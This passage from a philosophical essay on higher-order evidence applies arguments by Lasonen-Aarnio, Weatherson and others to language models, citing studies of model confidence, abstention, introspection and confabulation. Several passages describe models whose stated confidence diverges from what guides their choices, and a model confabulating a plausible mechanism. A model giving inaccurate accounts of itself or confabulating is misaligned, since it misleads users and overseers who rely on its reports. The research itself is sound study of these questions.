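This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but that something may not be confidence alone. The experimenters chose the two groups of questions partly by how strongly the model favored abstaining, so the difference they added could include a tendency to abstain that is separate from confidence. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift of confidence between the answers and abstaining, and about a quarter to a change in how the model converts confidence into a choice.

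Models do much worse when they have to work out how confident they need to be to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence *c* can expect *c* − (1 − *c*)λ points from answering, so it should answer only if *c* is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is about 91% for a penalty of 10 points and about 99% for a penalty of 100.

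Ten models took this test on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, and almost never abstained, however large the penalty. When the penalty was 10 or more, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 51%, but its choices matched the rule only 19% of the time. At a penalty of 100, a model that is 51% confident should expect to lose more than 48 points by answering. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. All ten would have scored better if the experimenters had applied the rule to the models' stated confidence.

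This looks like akrasia, because the models state doubt but act as if they had none. It could also be a habit of always answering, without any judgment that answering is a good idea. Wang and colleagues also concede that a model's choices might fit an internal probability that differs from the confidence it states. Its actions would then be consistent with its real confidence, and only its reports would be wrong.

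The two sets of results may be compatible. In one part of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models how confident they had to be to answer, and abstention depended on both that threshold and the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues' models, by contrast, had to derive the threshold from the penalty. Prompt wording also matters. The instruction that worked for GPT-4o hardly affected Gemma 3 27B, and the experimenters tried 20 paraphrases to find one that made Gemma abstain reliably. In Barkan and colleagues' experiments, models made decisions that were roughly rational given their own estimates but turned out badly because the estimates were too optimistic.

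### How models respond to contrary advice

Resistance to contrary advice is another sign of confidence, and testing it brings the experiments closer to the philosophical debate about disagreement. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it that another model trained on the same data had given the opposite answer. They also told it how accurate that model usually was. They had invented this adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy as they liked. In some trials they also hid Gemma's first answer from it.

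An ideal reasoner would weigh its confidence in its first answer against the adviser's accuracy. By Bayes' theorem, contrary advice from someone who is right 70% of the time should change your mind only if you were less than 70% confident to begin with. Gemma gave in much more easily when it couldn't see its first answer:

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal reasoner switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
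|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Even when the adviser was no more accurate than a coin toss, Gemma usually changed its answer if its confidence was below 77%. Above that level, the chance of a change dropped abruptly.

Gemma changed its answer after contrary advice in 39.2% of trials when its first answer was shown, compared with 85.0% when that answer was hidden. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 points, although it added no evidence about the city. A separate experiment with odd and even numbers suggests that Gemma wasn't just copying its first answer. When the experimenters replaced that answer with a wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the answer shown was its own.

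Some of Gemma's firmness had nothing to do with evidence, so it isn't the kind level-splitters defend. The advice was also partly first-order evidence, because another model's answer is some indication of the city's latitude. A warning that the model's reasoning is impaired, with no suggestion about which answer is right, would be a closer analogue of Aisha's altimeter.

### From self-reports to beliefs

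A high error estimate counts as self-doubt only if it reflects the model's view of itself. Agolli cites two studies on how well models can report on themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own behavior and found that they did this better than other models trained on the same behavior. This suggests that models have some access to themselves that an outsider lacks, but the advantage appeared only on simple tasks. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal states and asked the model about them. The most capable models succeeded on about 20% of trials under the best conditions. Lindsey concluded that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

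Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), whom Agolli cites, propose four criteria for when a model's internal state counts as belief-like. Roughly, the state should track the truth (accuracy), fit logically with the model's other states (coherence), work the same way across topics (uniformity), and influence what the model does (use).

By these criteria, the case for treating answer confidence as belief-like is mixed. GPT-4o's token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones well, and the abstention experiments are evidence that Gemma uses its internal confidence. But ratings that add up to 200% or more are badly incoherent, and Orgad and colleagues' classifiers transferred poorly, which is a reason to doubt uniformity. The case for domain error estimates is weaker. GPT-4o's advance estimates did track the difficulty of the questions, but they rose so much after the model had answered that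 they don't look like a settled view of its own reliability. Xu and colleagues also did not test whether the estimates influenced anything else the model did.

Even if both states were belief-like, they might not be independent. Agolli proposes to test this with a *double dissociation*, a pattern that neuropsychologists use as evidence that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. Suppose an evaluator with a good record warns the drug model that its reasoning about drug interactions is usually faulty. The experimenters first weaken the internal signal that makes the model stand by its answer, without changing the warning or the evaluator's record. If the two states are separate, the model should become more likely to drop the answer, while its judgment about whether the answer is justified stays the same. They then leave the signal alone and make the evaluator's record worse. That judgment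 should change, but the model should still keep its answer whenever the signal is strong.

The abstention experiment with Gemma completes part of the first step, since changing an internal signal changed how often the model stood by an answer. Experimenters would still have to show that the model's judgment about its own justification stayed the same. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because Kumaran found that altering the internal states of a newer model, Gemma 4, along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often it abstained. If a model's judgment about its justification depends on the same states, altering them will change that judgment too, and the model will fail the test. Its domain error estimate might still be independent.

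If a model passed, one could still describe it as two subsystems with one attitude each, rather than a single thinker with both.

Agolli also points out that these studies measure whether answers are correct, while the doubt at issue in akrasia is about whether the reasoning was sound. A model guided by a signal that tracks only correctness would keep a true conclusion it had reached by bad reasoning. To distinguish this signal from one that tracks soundness, experimenters would need problems on which a model reaches the truth by faulty steps, and others on which it reasons well from misleading information and gets the wrong answer. According to Agolli, no study has yet measured a signal that tracks soundness.

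## Lasonen-Aarnio's argument that self-doubt need not defeat a belief

Suppose a model believes its warning about the two medicines but also judges, on separate grounds, that the reasoning behind the warning is probably unsound. Most epistemologists would say it should give up the warning, or at least become less confident in it. In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013; final version 2014) argues that it may be rational to do neither. She examines the ways self-doubt might defeat a well-supported belief and finds serious problems with each.

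### Why the support survives the warning

The argument is simplest when the evidence guarantees the conclusion, as in a version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel. When she notices her altitude, she gains evidence but loses none, so her total evidence still entails that she has enough. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, she must still believe this. If she must also suspend judgment because of the risk of hypoxia, she faces the kind of dilemma Christensen described.

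Lasonen-Aarnio's own argument also covers evidence that falls short of proof. She starts from the widely held view that a belief is justified when it comes from applying a correct rule. One plausible rule is to believe that things are as they look, unless you have reason to think that looks are a poor guide in your situation. Suppose it looks to you as if it is snowing, but you have strong but misleading evidence that someone has given you a drug that makes people misjudge how things look to them. This evidence gives you reason to think that you are bad at telling how things look, but not that looks are a poor guide to the weather. Since you haven't taken the drug, it really does look to you as if it is snowing, and the rule still requires you to believe that it is.

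If the evidence about the drug defeats your belief anyway, following a correct rule is not enough to justify the belief. You must also lack strong evidence that it came from faulty reasoning. Lasonen-Aarnio calls a theory with both conditions *two-tiered*. If such a theory implies that you should now suspend judgment, some correct rule must require you to. But the rule about looks still requires belief, so two correct rules conflict. Rewriting the rules as permissions doesn't help, since you can't both have and lack permission to believe the same thing.

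The problem also arises for theories that don't mention rules. Some philosophers think a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process. But someone with an infallible gift for logic might be told, falsely, that she has swallowed a pill that causes undetectable mistakes. Her gift would be as reliable as before, so these philosophers, too, need a second condition to explain how the news could defeat her beliefs.

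Perhaps Aisha should treat her altitude as more evidence and weigh it with the rest. The standard way to do this is to *conditionalize*, which means that after learning something, you adopt the credences you previously had on the supposition that it was true. Lasonen-Aarnio is sympathetic to treating warnings as ordinary evidence, but she doubts that this always produces defeat. Suppose you learn that a drug has made you bad at conditionalizing. If you conditionalize on that, you have evidence that your new credences are faulty too. Anyone who thinks such evidence always defeats has to say that those credences are also unjustified.

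### Looking for a rule that settles the conflict

Trying to repair the rule about looks by adding an exception for cases where you have evidence that you are misapplying it leads to a regress. You could then get evidence that you are misapplying the amended rule, or that the amended rule is incorrect. A second exception would cover that evidence, but not evidence against the rule with two exceptions, and so on.

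Christensen accepts the conflict and still thinks that Aisha should lose confidence. Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that he can hold both views. If the two requirements bind her equally, there must be some reason why losing confidence is the lesser failing. A third rule, to heed the warning when the other two conflict, would only add another rule to the conflict. In his comparison with an efficient car, Christensen assumes that getting closer to an ideal is always an improvement. Lasonen-Aarnio denies that this holds in general, since someone who can't afford a whole bridge shouldn't build as much of one as she can.

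A hierarchy would rank the rules. A *meta-rule*, a rule about which rules to follow, could put heeding warnings above trusting one's gauges. But Aisha might then hear from a trustworthy source that this ranking is wrong, or that pilots at her altitude usually misapply it. If that evidence defeats what the meta-rule requires, she needs a further rule for choosing between meta-rules, which can be defeated in the same way. She might have to go up any number of levels to find a requirement that nothing defeats, and Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that a finite being could follow such a system. The regress stops only if some rule is immune to evidence against it.

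The third option replaces all these rules with a single *Über-rule*, which assigns the right response to every possible body of evidence, so there are no other correct rules for it to conflict with. Lasonen-Aarnio asks you to imagine reading on a chart what this rule requires in your situation, while a trustworthy oracle tells you that the chart's verdict is incorrect. The oracle's testimony seems to defeat the verdict, whatever it was. Defenders could say that the rule gives no verdict in such cases, and she grants that such a rule may be possible. But it probably can't be stated in finite terms, so people could hardly use it as a guide. It would also make familiar rules of inference incorrect, since following them would sometimes be irrational.

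According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the stopping point matters because, if some rule has to be immune to higher-order evidence, one can ask why it shouldn't be the rule Aisha originally applied to her gauges.

Lasonen-Aarnio traces the problem to two assumptions. She accepts the first, that for any rule, people could get evidence that a belief they formed by following it is flawed. She rejects the second, that rationality always requires them to revise the belief when that happens. On her view, it can be true that Aisha should believe that she ought to drop her belief, even though it is false that she ought to drop it. Lasonen-Aarnio still thinks people are open to criticism for ignoring warnings, because doing so shows bad dispositions, but she denies that this makes their beliefs irrational.

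Her argument, which she presents as tentative, has a gap. The regress shows at most that defeat must stop somewhere. The cases used to generate it involve oracles and doubts about meta-rules, whereas Aisha's doubt comes only from an altimeter. Someone could accept that defeat fails in those strange cases and still hold that it occurs in Aisha's, but they would need a non-arbitrary reason for stopping at one point rather than another.

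### Bradley and Skipper on whether the original rule still applies

Bradley (2019), in *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?*, rejects the premise that Aisha's original rule still requires belief after the warning. He thinks the rule of believing what you see has an unstated exception for cases where you have strong evidence against the rule, just as promises normally create duties but not when made at gunpoint. If you know that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, you have nothing to regret when you decline to believe that a red-looking table is red. Bradley therefore finds no residue of the kind Christensen describes.

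Bradley concedes that the list of exceptions may be infinite, but he still defends the Über-rule. He pictures a rational person as starting with probabilities for every possibility and updating them as evidence comes in. Short rules such as "believe what you see" summarize patterns in those probabilities. He doesn't think the Über-rule has to offer guidance, but he argues that it could, because people can follow rules they can't state. For example, most speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks.

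He also thinks one can doubt the Über-rule while obeying it. Suppose something looks red to you, you have no other evidence, and the right credence that it is red is 90%. An informant then tells you, falsely, that the right credence on that evidence is only 50%. You settle on 70%. You haven't broken the rule, because your evidence now includes the testimony, and 70% may be what the rule requires for the larger body of evidence. You can also doubt whether 70% is right, provided the chance that it is too high balances the chance that it is too low.

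The same reasoning could apply to the drug model. The right credence might be 95% given the pharmacology alone and 75% given the pharmacology together with the model's record. In that case, the model wouldn't break any rule by lowering its credence to 75%.

This shows only that defeat is possible. The Über-rule by definition requires whatever response is right, so if Lasonen-Aarnio is correct, it requires the model to keep its confidence at 95%. Bradley argues that a warning cancels a rule by relying on the principle that it is never rational to believe something while believing that one shouldn't. Level-splitters deny that principle, so his reply will persuade only those who already accept it.

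Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, distinguishes two things one might mean by a correct rule. Modus ponens, the rule that takes you from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q", never leads from truths to a falsehood, but it doesn't follow that using it is always rational, just as it isn't always rational to believe something true. Skipper proposes a provisional version, on which you should follow modus ponens unless some correct rule requires you to believe that modus ponens is incorrect or that you are likely to misapply it.

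Evidence against the provisional version requires a second layer of exceptions, and Skipper accepts that the layers never end. He thinks this is harmless because the first layer settles ordinary cases. For example, if Suzy hears from a reliable source that she has taken a drug that impairs simple deductions, she needs only the first layer.

Suzy might later learn that the provisional rule is itself incorrect, without learning why. It might have too many exceptions, in which case she should go back to her conclusion, or too few, in which case she should still suspend judgment. Skipper suggests there may be no fact about which of these she should do, which seems tolerable for such an unusual case.

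Skipper has a second reply for those who prefer a two-tiered theory. He accepts that correct rules can conflict but denies that each of them creates an obligation. On a two-tiered theory, following a correct rule isn't enough for rationality, so when a warning arrives, the old rule can still prescribe belief without Aisha being obliged to follow it. She therefore isn't caught between two obligations. Skipper still relies on the hierarchy to explain why she ought to suspend judgment. He admits that he hasn't worked out its details, but he thinks it can guide people in ordinary cases for the same reason that his layered rule can.

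### Conee on where defeat stops

Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, denies that a theory of justification has to supply rules that people can follow. A theory of what knowledge is doesn't have to tell anyone how to get it, and he thinks the same is true of justification. On this view, the complexity of the rules is no objection, but the case of the oracle still is. Conee first makes that case as strong as he can.

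Suppose a woman has just enough evidence to justify believing that it will rain. She reads the Über-rule's verdict on her situation, and a trustworthy oracle tells her that the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is to believe it will rain, the oracle's denial undermines her modest evidence, so she should withhold judgment. If the verdict is to withhold judgment, the oracle's denial does not weaken her evidence for rain, so she should believe it will rain. Either way the verdict is wrong, so it seems there can be no such rule.

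Conee replies that the story assumes, without justification, that the verdict stays correct after the oracle denies it. The denial is part of the woman's situation, so it affects which verdict is correct. Similarly, at any moment there are simple sentences you aren't thinking about. If someone shows you one, you start thinking about it, but that doesn't mean there were no such sentences. Conee adds that the oracle story differs from Bradley's example, in which the informant was wrong about the evidence you had before he spoke.

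In a footnote, Lasonen-Aarnio describes evidence that seems to leave no rational response. In Conee's strongest versions of the case, you have a reliable forecast of rain, and a trustworthy source tells you that a drug has made every attitude you might take to the forecast almost certainly unjustified. Conee thinks you should withhold judgment, because doing so is justified whenever you have no undefeated reason to believe or disbelieve. The warning can defeat a belief by taking away the support it needs, but withholding judgment doesn't need support.

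This gives a principled account of where defeat stops. Conee acknowledges that he is also conceding something to Lasonen-Aarnio, because on his view you can be justified in withholding judgment despite strong evidence that you aren't. He doesn't extend this to belief.

Conee's answer fits the drug model only if the model has outright beliefs rather than degrees of confidence. If the model withdrew its warning and replied that it couldn't tell, it would be withholding judgment. If it instead lowered its confidence from 95% to 60%, it would still be taking a position that needs support, and further evidence could suggest that 60% was unjustified too. Conee discusses only belief, disbelief and withholding, so people who use credences need some other stopping point.

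### What could count as a model's evidence

Everyone in this debate assumes that the belief had good support before the warning, as Aisha's did from her gauges. The model would have comparable support if a user pasted a leaflet about the two medicines into the conversation. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models were confident and accurate when the prompt contained correct, relevant evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. But the drug model has no document in its prompt, so it is less obvious what its evidence is.

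One candidate is the text the model learned from. In the example, the pharmacology in that text supports the warning. But the model can't consult the text, any more than a doctor can consult a lecture she has forgotten. Only the text's effect on the model remains. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, describes this effect as a store of word associations, which training strengthens when words often occur together. These associations may reflect opinions as well as facts, and a mistake that many websites repeat would strengthen them just as a truth would.

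So when the model recalls that two medicines interact, its position is like that of a person who seems to remember something but can't say where she learned it. A sensible rule for her is to trust what she seems to remember unless she has reason to think her memory is a poor guide to the subject. The 40% error rate is such a reason. The rule about looks has a similar exception for situations in which looks are a poor guide. Because the exception applies, the rule no longer requires belief, and the conflict that Lasonen-Aarnio's argument relies on doesn't arise.

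Lasonen-Aarnio herself distinguishes evidence of unreliability from evidence of irrationality, and her argument is about the latter. She doubts that the first is always evidence of the second. Someone who learns that she is a brain in a vat, receiving artificial experiences, learns that her senses are unreliable, but many philosophers would still say that she was rational to trust them until then. Lasonen-Aarnio also doubts that rules can handle ordinary defeat, so she might resist the comparison with memory. But the argument from conflicting rules wouldn't by itself show that a poor track record fails to defeat a recalled answer.

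A model could have a better reason for being 95% confident. GPT-4o's token probabilities were a good guide to which of its factual answers were right, so a strong recollection may be more reliable than an average one. If the drug model had evidence that this was true of its own, it could reasonably treat the warning as an exception to its error rate, and it wouldn't need level-splitting.

### Derivation compared with recall

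Now suppose the model writes out its reasoning. The first medicine blocks an enzyme that the body needs to clear the second medicine, and the second medicine is dangerous if the body can't clear it. Taking the two together is therefore dangerous. Evidence about the model's track record can't make this inference invalid.

Lasonen-Aarnio's argument is much stronger here. If you are certain of premises that entail a conclusion, conditionalizing on any further information consistent with them leaves you certain of the conclusion. A warning that the model often makes faulty inferences therefore can't lower its confidence by conditionalization. If the warning defeats the belief at all, it does so while the premises still entail the conclusion, which is the conflict she describes.

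But the model recalled all three premises. If it is right about such facts 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are true is only about 22%. The derivation supports the step from premises to conclusion, but the premises are as open to doubt as anything else the model recalls. It protects the whole answer only when the premises are not in doubt, as in a logic puzzle that states them. The model can't tell from an overall error rate of 40% whether its mistakes come from false premises or bad inferences, so it would need a more detailed record to know which to doubt.

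Even valid written steps wouldn't justify the model's belief if it had settled on the answer first and added the steps afterwards. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives some evidence that written steps can affect a model's answer. Models had to estimate a probability from a series of outcomes, which they saw either one by one or as totals. When the totals were first written out in a reasoning step, the models gave 64 observations roughly the weight they deserved in both formats. Their answers also followed the written total when it was wrong. So a model can reason from what it has written, but it may rely on a false step just as it would on a true one.

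In that case even a valid derivation would not help, because the false step has no support. Lasonen-Aarnio defends beliefs that come from applying correct rules to one's evidence, and high confidence is not evidence that a belief was formed this way. GPT-4o got most of the hard factual questions wrong despite its high confidence. Its evidence could have supported those answers that strongly only if the evidence was misleading most of the time. GPT-4o was more likely overconfident.

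Two models could therefore give the same warning with the same 95% confidence and the same 40% error estimate, one because it had reasoned correctly from good information and the other because it had learned a popular mistake. Lasonen-Aarnio's argument could defend only the first. A user who saw only the two percentages could not tell which model she was using.

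## Weatherson's argument that judgments about evidence do not replace it

In *Normative Externalism*, Brian Weatherson (2019) argues that we should assess people by the correct standards, whether or not they accept those standards or could reasonably have come to accept them. He calls this view normative externalism because the most important standards are typically external to the person being assessed. On this view, a belief is rational if it responds correctly to the evidence, whatever the believer thinks of her own response. Two models that state the same confidence and the same error rate can therefore differ in rationality, if only one of them has responded correctly to its evidence.

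### Correct standards in ethics and in epistemology

The first half of the book concerns ethics. Robespierre acted on his principles when he directed the Terror in revolutionary France, and it would have been better if he hadn't. Field (2020), in her review of the book, quotes Weatherson as saying that we should conform to good principles "because they are good, not because they are one's own".

An internalist, who assesses people from their own point of view, can reply that Robespierre had ample reason to see that his principles were wrong, and that perhaps what matters is following the principles it is rational for you to accept. Weatherson then asks what makes it rational to accept a principle, which is where the ethical half of the book depends on the epistemic half. He imagines Antoine, who thinks that certain pranksters deserve to die and whose other beliefs and intuitions all fit with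 this. If coherence is enough for rationality, the internalist still has to approve of Antoine. If rationality depends on what the evidence really supports, the internalist can reject Antoine's principle, but only by using an external standard.

Russell (2020), reviewing *Normative Externalism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, thinks these are not the only options. He readily grants that accepting a standard does not make it worth following, but finds it much harder to believe that it doesn't matter at all whether accepting it is rational for you. As a standard between Antoine's and the external one, he proposes doing the best you can with the evidence you have and should have. Antoine and Robespierre were probably negligent, so they fail it. Huck Finn might meet it even if he handed the runaway slave Jim over to the authorities, provided he had honestly weighed what his parents and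 teachers told him against what he had learned from knowing Jim. He would act wrongly, but Russell thinks he would be blameless.

An externalist can reply that this judges Huck, not what he did. Weatherson distinguishes the rationality of a belief from the wisdom of the believer, so he can say that someone reasoned as carefully as anyone could ask and still reached an irrational conclusion. This reply is easier to make about belief than action, because Russell reads Weatherson as holding that whoever acts wrongly is at least partly to blame. An externalist can also point out that people can be wrong about whether they have done their best, so Russell's standard is partly external too.

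The ethical half of Weatherson's book also supports the epistemic half. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009), an unpublished manuscript that anticipates the book, describes a student, Frances, who rightly believes that one may lie to prevent a serious wrong. Brilliant professors then give her arguments against lying that are much stronger than any she can offer in reply. When a man with an axe comes looking for her flatmate, she should lie to him, even though she should believe that lying is wrong. So what a person should do can differ from what she should believe she should do. By analogy, what she should believe can differ from what she should believe she should believe.

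One might object that people choose their actions but not their beliefs. Weatherson replies that this difference would only help his argument, because we judge involuntary processes such as digestion by how well they work, not by whether they fit the person's opinions about them. But the analogy has another weakness. It is obvious that Frances should lie, partly because her flatmate will otherwise be in great danger, while nothing similar makes it obvious that Aisha should go on believing that she has enough fuel.

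### How a judgment might screen off evidence

The more distinctive part of his case is an account of why so many philosophers think that self-doubt defeats belief. He traces their view to an assumption about evidence, which he states using an idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Evidence C *screens off* evidence B if B supports a claim on its own but makes no difference once you have C. For example, a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene support the claim that she is guilty, because they indicate that she was there. If you already know that she was there during the crime, the fingerprints add nothing. In terms of probability, where A is the claim that she is guilty,

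P(A | B) > P(A), but P(A | B and C) = P(A | C).

Weatherson argues against the principle that judgments screen evidence. According to this principle, once a rational person has drawn a conclusion from her evidence, the fact that she drew it replaces the evidence, which then adds no further support. The principle has some appeal because it avoids counting evidence twice. If a good doctor chooses a dose, her choice gives other people a reason to think the dose is right. But if she treats her own choice as a further reason, in addition to the patient's chart, she seems to count the chart twice. She can avoid this by relying only on her choice, as the principle says, or only on the chart, which is the option Weatherson prefers.

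The two options lead to different conclusions in a variation on one of Christensen's cases. Nora and Tom are medical residents who have each been awake for 36 hours. Each has to choose between 50 and 100 micrograms of a drug. Before they saw their patients' charts, the two doses were equally likely to be right. Each concludes that the dose should be 100 micrograms, and then learns that residents this tired choose correctly only 60% of the time. Nora's chart makes 100 micrograms 95% likely to be right. Tom's makes 50 micrograms 95% likely, but he misread it.

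If judgments screen evidence, the charts no longer count. Nora and Tom each have only the fact that an exhausted resident chose 100 micrograms, so each should be 60% confident in that dose. On Weatherson's view, Nora should be 95% confident in it and Tom 5%. Both have reason to doubt that they read their charts properly, but Nora's reason is misleading. If someone asks Nora why she thinks she is among the 60%, she can only point to the chart. Weatherson thinks this is "not a bad position to be in", because people should be able to defend their judgments with the evidence behind them. In the book he also answers the objection that his view allows circular reasoning.

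As Weatherson states it, the screening principle applies only to rational judgments, so strictly it covers Nora and not Tom. The restriction prevents what he calls *epistemic laundering*, in which an irrational judgment becomes respectable because someone has made it. Without it, if an equally tired colleague made the same mistake with Tom's chart, their errors were independent and the chart no longer counted, the two judgments together would make 100 micrograms about 69% likely, although the chart strongly supports 50. With the restriction, however, whether the principle applies to Tom depends on whether he judged rationally, which he can't tell, so the principle itself becomes partly external.

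Weatherson argues that several well-known views depend on screening, including Elga's view that you should give an equally reliable person's opinion the same weight as your own. Suppose two friends split a $70 restaurant bill and each add a 20% tip. One calculates that she owes $42, and the other gets $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, their answers may cancel out. But half the bill is still $35, and 20% of that is $7. These facts favor $42 unless the answers have screened them off.

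Egan and Elga discuss a driver who usually takes the wrong road, even after allowing for this tendency. They say he should suspend judgment at an unfamiliar junction, because any opinion he formed would be evidence against itself. Weatherson considers a version in which nine experts have told the driver to turn left. If the driver then judges that left is correct, his judgment is some evidence that it isn't, but he still has the experts' testimony. He has to suspend judgment only if his own opinion has replaced that testimony.

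### The regress

If Nora's judgment screens off her chart, her evidence is now the fact that she made that judgment. She uses this fact to judge that 100 micrograms is probably right. By the same principle, the fact that she made this new judgment screens off the fact that she made the old one. She can then judge again on that basis, and so on without end. Every judgment screens off the evidence it rests on, so Nora is left with no evidence.

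A defender might say that the regress is harmless because the later judgments all agree. Nora is now 60% confident, and if tired residents who correct themselves to 60% are right 60% of the time, she has no reason to move again. Weatherson replies that rational judgments aren't always stable in this way. He imagines being a good judge of baseball who is slightly overconfident and knows it. When his credence in a result is *x*, the rational credence for someone who knows only that is

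*y* = *x* + sin(2π*x*)/50.

A credence of 75% should therefore become 73%. Applying the formula again gives about 71%, and further corrections move the figure toward 50%. The formula leaves only credences of 0%, 50% and 100% unchanged. But if the home team is much stronger, he should be fairly confident, without being certain, that it will win.

The example works only if the person in it is still overconfident after correcting himself. If the formula describes only his unaided first guesses, he can correct once, from 75% to 73%, and stop. Weatherson needs someone like Egan and Elga's driver, who makes mistakes even in his final, considered opinions.

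Alternatively, a defender could let the first judgment screen off the evidence but deny that later judgments screen off earlier ones. Weatherson compares this to an exception that Elga makes for his own view of disagreement. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013) explains why such a view might need an exception. Not everyone believes that you should move halfway toward an equally reliable person who disagrees with you, so anyone who does seems obliged to become less confident of it. Elga replies that people should partly defer to each other about ordinary questions but not about how to respond to disagreement.

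To show how odd this is, the manuscript describes a basket that everyone knows to contain two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. One person thinks it contains four pieces of fruit, and another thinks five. Two more people disagree about how the first pair should respond to their disagreement. On Elga's approach, the person who says four should move somewhat towards the other's view, while whoever has the right theory of disagreement need not. Weatherson thinks this is the wrong way round, because the number of pieces is obvious and the theory is hard. He thinks that if screening has to stop somewhere, it should stop at the original evidence. In the book, he therefore reverses the principle, so that a person's reasons for a judgment screen off the judgment. He argues that no other way of stopping the regress is well motivated.

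Most questions are harder than the fruit basket one, where the original evidence looks like the natural place to stop. With a difficult drug question, the original judgment may be intricate, while correcting it for a known error rate may take only simple arithmetic. Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, also draws a weaker conclusion from a similar regress in ethics. He accepts that some norm must bind everyone whatever they believe about it, but he tries to keep higher-level norms that tell people what to do when they are uncertain about basic principles. As with Lasonen-Aarnio's regress, showing that the regress must stop somewhere doesn't show that it stops at the standard Nora applied to her chart.

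### Whether self-doubt needs the screening principle

The regress matters only if those who think self-doubt defeats belief are committed to screening. Weatherson claims only that Christensen's argument has a serious flaw without the principle, not that Christensen argues from it. Russell disagrees, using one of the book's examples. Danail tells Milica that he saw a friend at the mall. Milica then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very unreliable at processing testimony. Russell thinks she should become less confident because she can't trust her interpretation of the testimony, but that the testimony itself is still good and needn't drop out of her evidence.

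The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the related idea that Aisha should set her fuel readings aside once she learns about her altitude, even though she still has them. If it takes a specific warning to make her set them aside, forming a judgment isn't enough to start a regress. That would take a further warning, about how she had responded to the first one.

Weatherson's manuscript suggests the reply that evidence against an inference first undermines the belief that the inference is a good one. Whether it also undermines the conclusion depends on whether you needed that belief to draw it. You shouldn't trust a kitchen scale unless you have reason to think it reliable. But you can't need such a reason for every inference, since you would have to make other inferences to get it. Some inferences must be basic, such as the step from "it is not true that it isn't raining" to "it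 is raining". A student who hears a talented but mistaken logician lecture against this step might lose her justification for thinking it sound, but she could still be justified in taking it.

This claim covers less than Weatherson needs. He makes it only for fairly weak warnings, which take away someone's reason to call an inference good without giving her reason to call it bad. Milica's warning seems stronger. Working out a dose from a chart also isn't a basic inference, so it is unclear how he can use this account to defend Nora.

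In the book he takes a firmer position, which he calls *Change Evidentialism*. On this view, a rational person never has to change her attitude to a claim unless her evidence for or against that claim changes. What Milica learns about the drug doesn't suggest that the friend was elsewhere, or that Danail is an unreliable witness, so she should go on believing him. Nora wouldn't have to change her view either. But Russell sees Milica as a counterexample to Change Evidentialism, and it is hard to see how the principle can settle the case without assuming what Russell denies.

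Weatherson explains why it seems that Nora should lose confidence. It would clearly be wrong for her to give the drug without checking, and Christensen infers from this that she should be less sure of the dose. But a doctor's duty of care may require more than a rational belief. Perhaps she should act only if the medical evidence and the evidence about her own reliability both favor acting. Nora could then rationally believe the dose is 100 micrograms and still have to ask a colleague to check it.

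He supports this with a case in which a doctor has reason to suspect that she is too cautious, rather than too confident. Helen has been on duty for 12 hours, which in the story makes most doctors too cautious, though she happens to be immune. Her patient probably needs 100 micrograms of a drug, but the drug would be harmful on some realistic explanations of his symptoms. Further tests would rule these out but would leave him in discomfort for longer. If Helen corrected for her supposed caution, she would skip the tests, and Weatherson thinks that would be terrible medicine.

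He also treats Helen's case as evidence against screening, but his own explanation weakens that evidence. If a duty of care can stop Nora from acting on a rational belief, it can also stop Helen. Helen might be right to become more confident in the drug and still have to order the tests.

### Two models with the same self-assessment

Suppose two models each estimate that they are wrong on 40% of drug questions, and each warns with 95% confidence against taking the same two medicines together. The first model's training text included sound pharmacology about the pair, and its answer depends on that pharmacology. The second model's training text contained nothing relevant to the pair, so the model invented a plausible mechanism. Such an invention, made without intent to deceive, is a *confabulation*.

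If judgments screen evidence, both models can rely only on the fact that a model with a 60% success rate gave this answer, so both should be 60% confident. On Weatherson's view, it may be rational for the informed model to be 95% confident, but it is not rational for the confabulating model. That is true even if the medicines really are dangerous together, since a confabulated answer can be true by luck. The external standard concerns evidence rather than truth, so a model that learned from many false reports that seemed trustworthy might also be rational, though wrong.

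Weatherson accepts that evidence of an unreliable source can defeat a belief, so his argument, like Lasonen-Aarnio's, is a weaker defense of the informed model if the model is only recalling the interaction. The defense is clearer if a user has pasted in a leaflet that describes the interaction, the model has read it correctly, and the 40% is how often it misreads leaflets. The confabulating model would then be one that reported a warning its leaflet didn't contain.

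Neither model can use its two percentages to determine which one it is. Weatherson says that someone who has weighed evidence, unlike someone whose belief came from a pill, can defend her belief and knows when she would give it up. But asking a model for its reasons may not help much, because the confabulating model could also produce a fluent defense.

This makes the view hard to use as guidance. If we told both models to be confident only when their evidence supports the answer, both could accept the advice and change nothing. Russell makes the same complaint about the ethical half of the book. Zania has to decide whether to prank one person to stop others from pranking a hundred. Weatherson says she should do it if consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, is true, and shouldn't if a rival theory that forbids it is true. He adds that there is nothing more to say, which doesn't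 help her decide.

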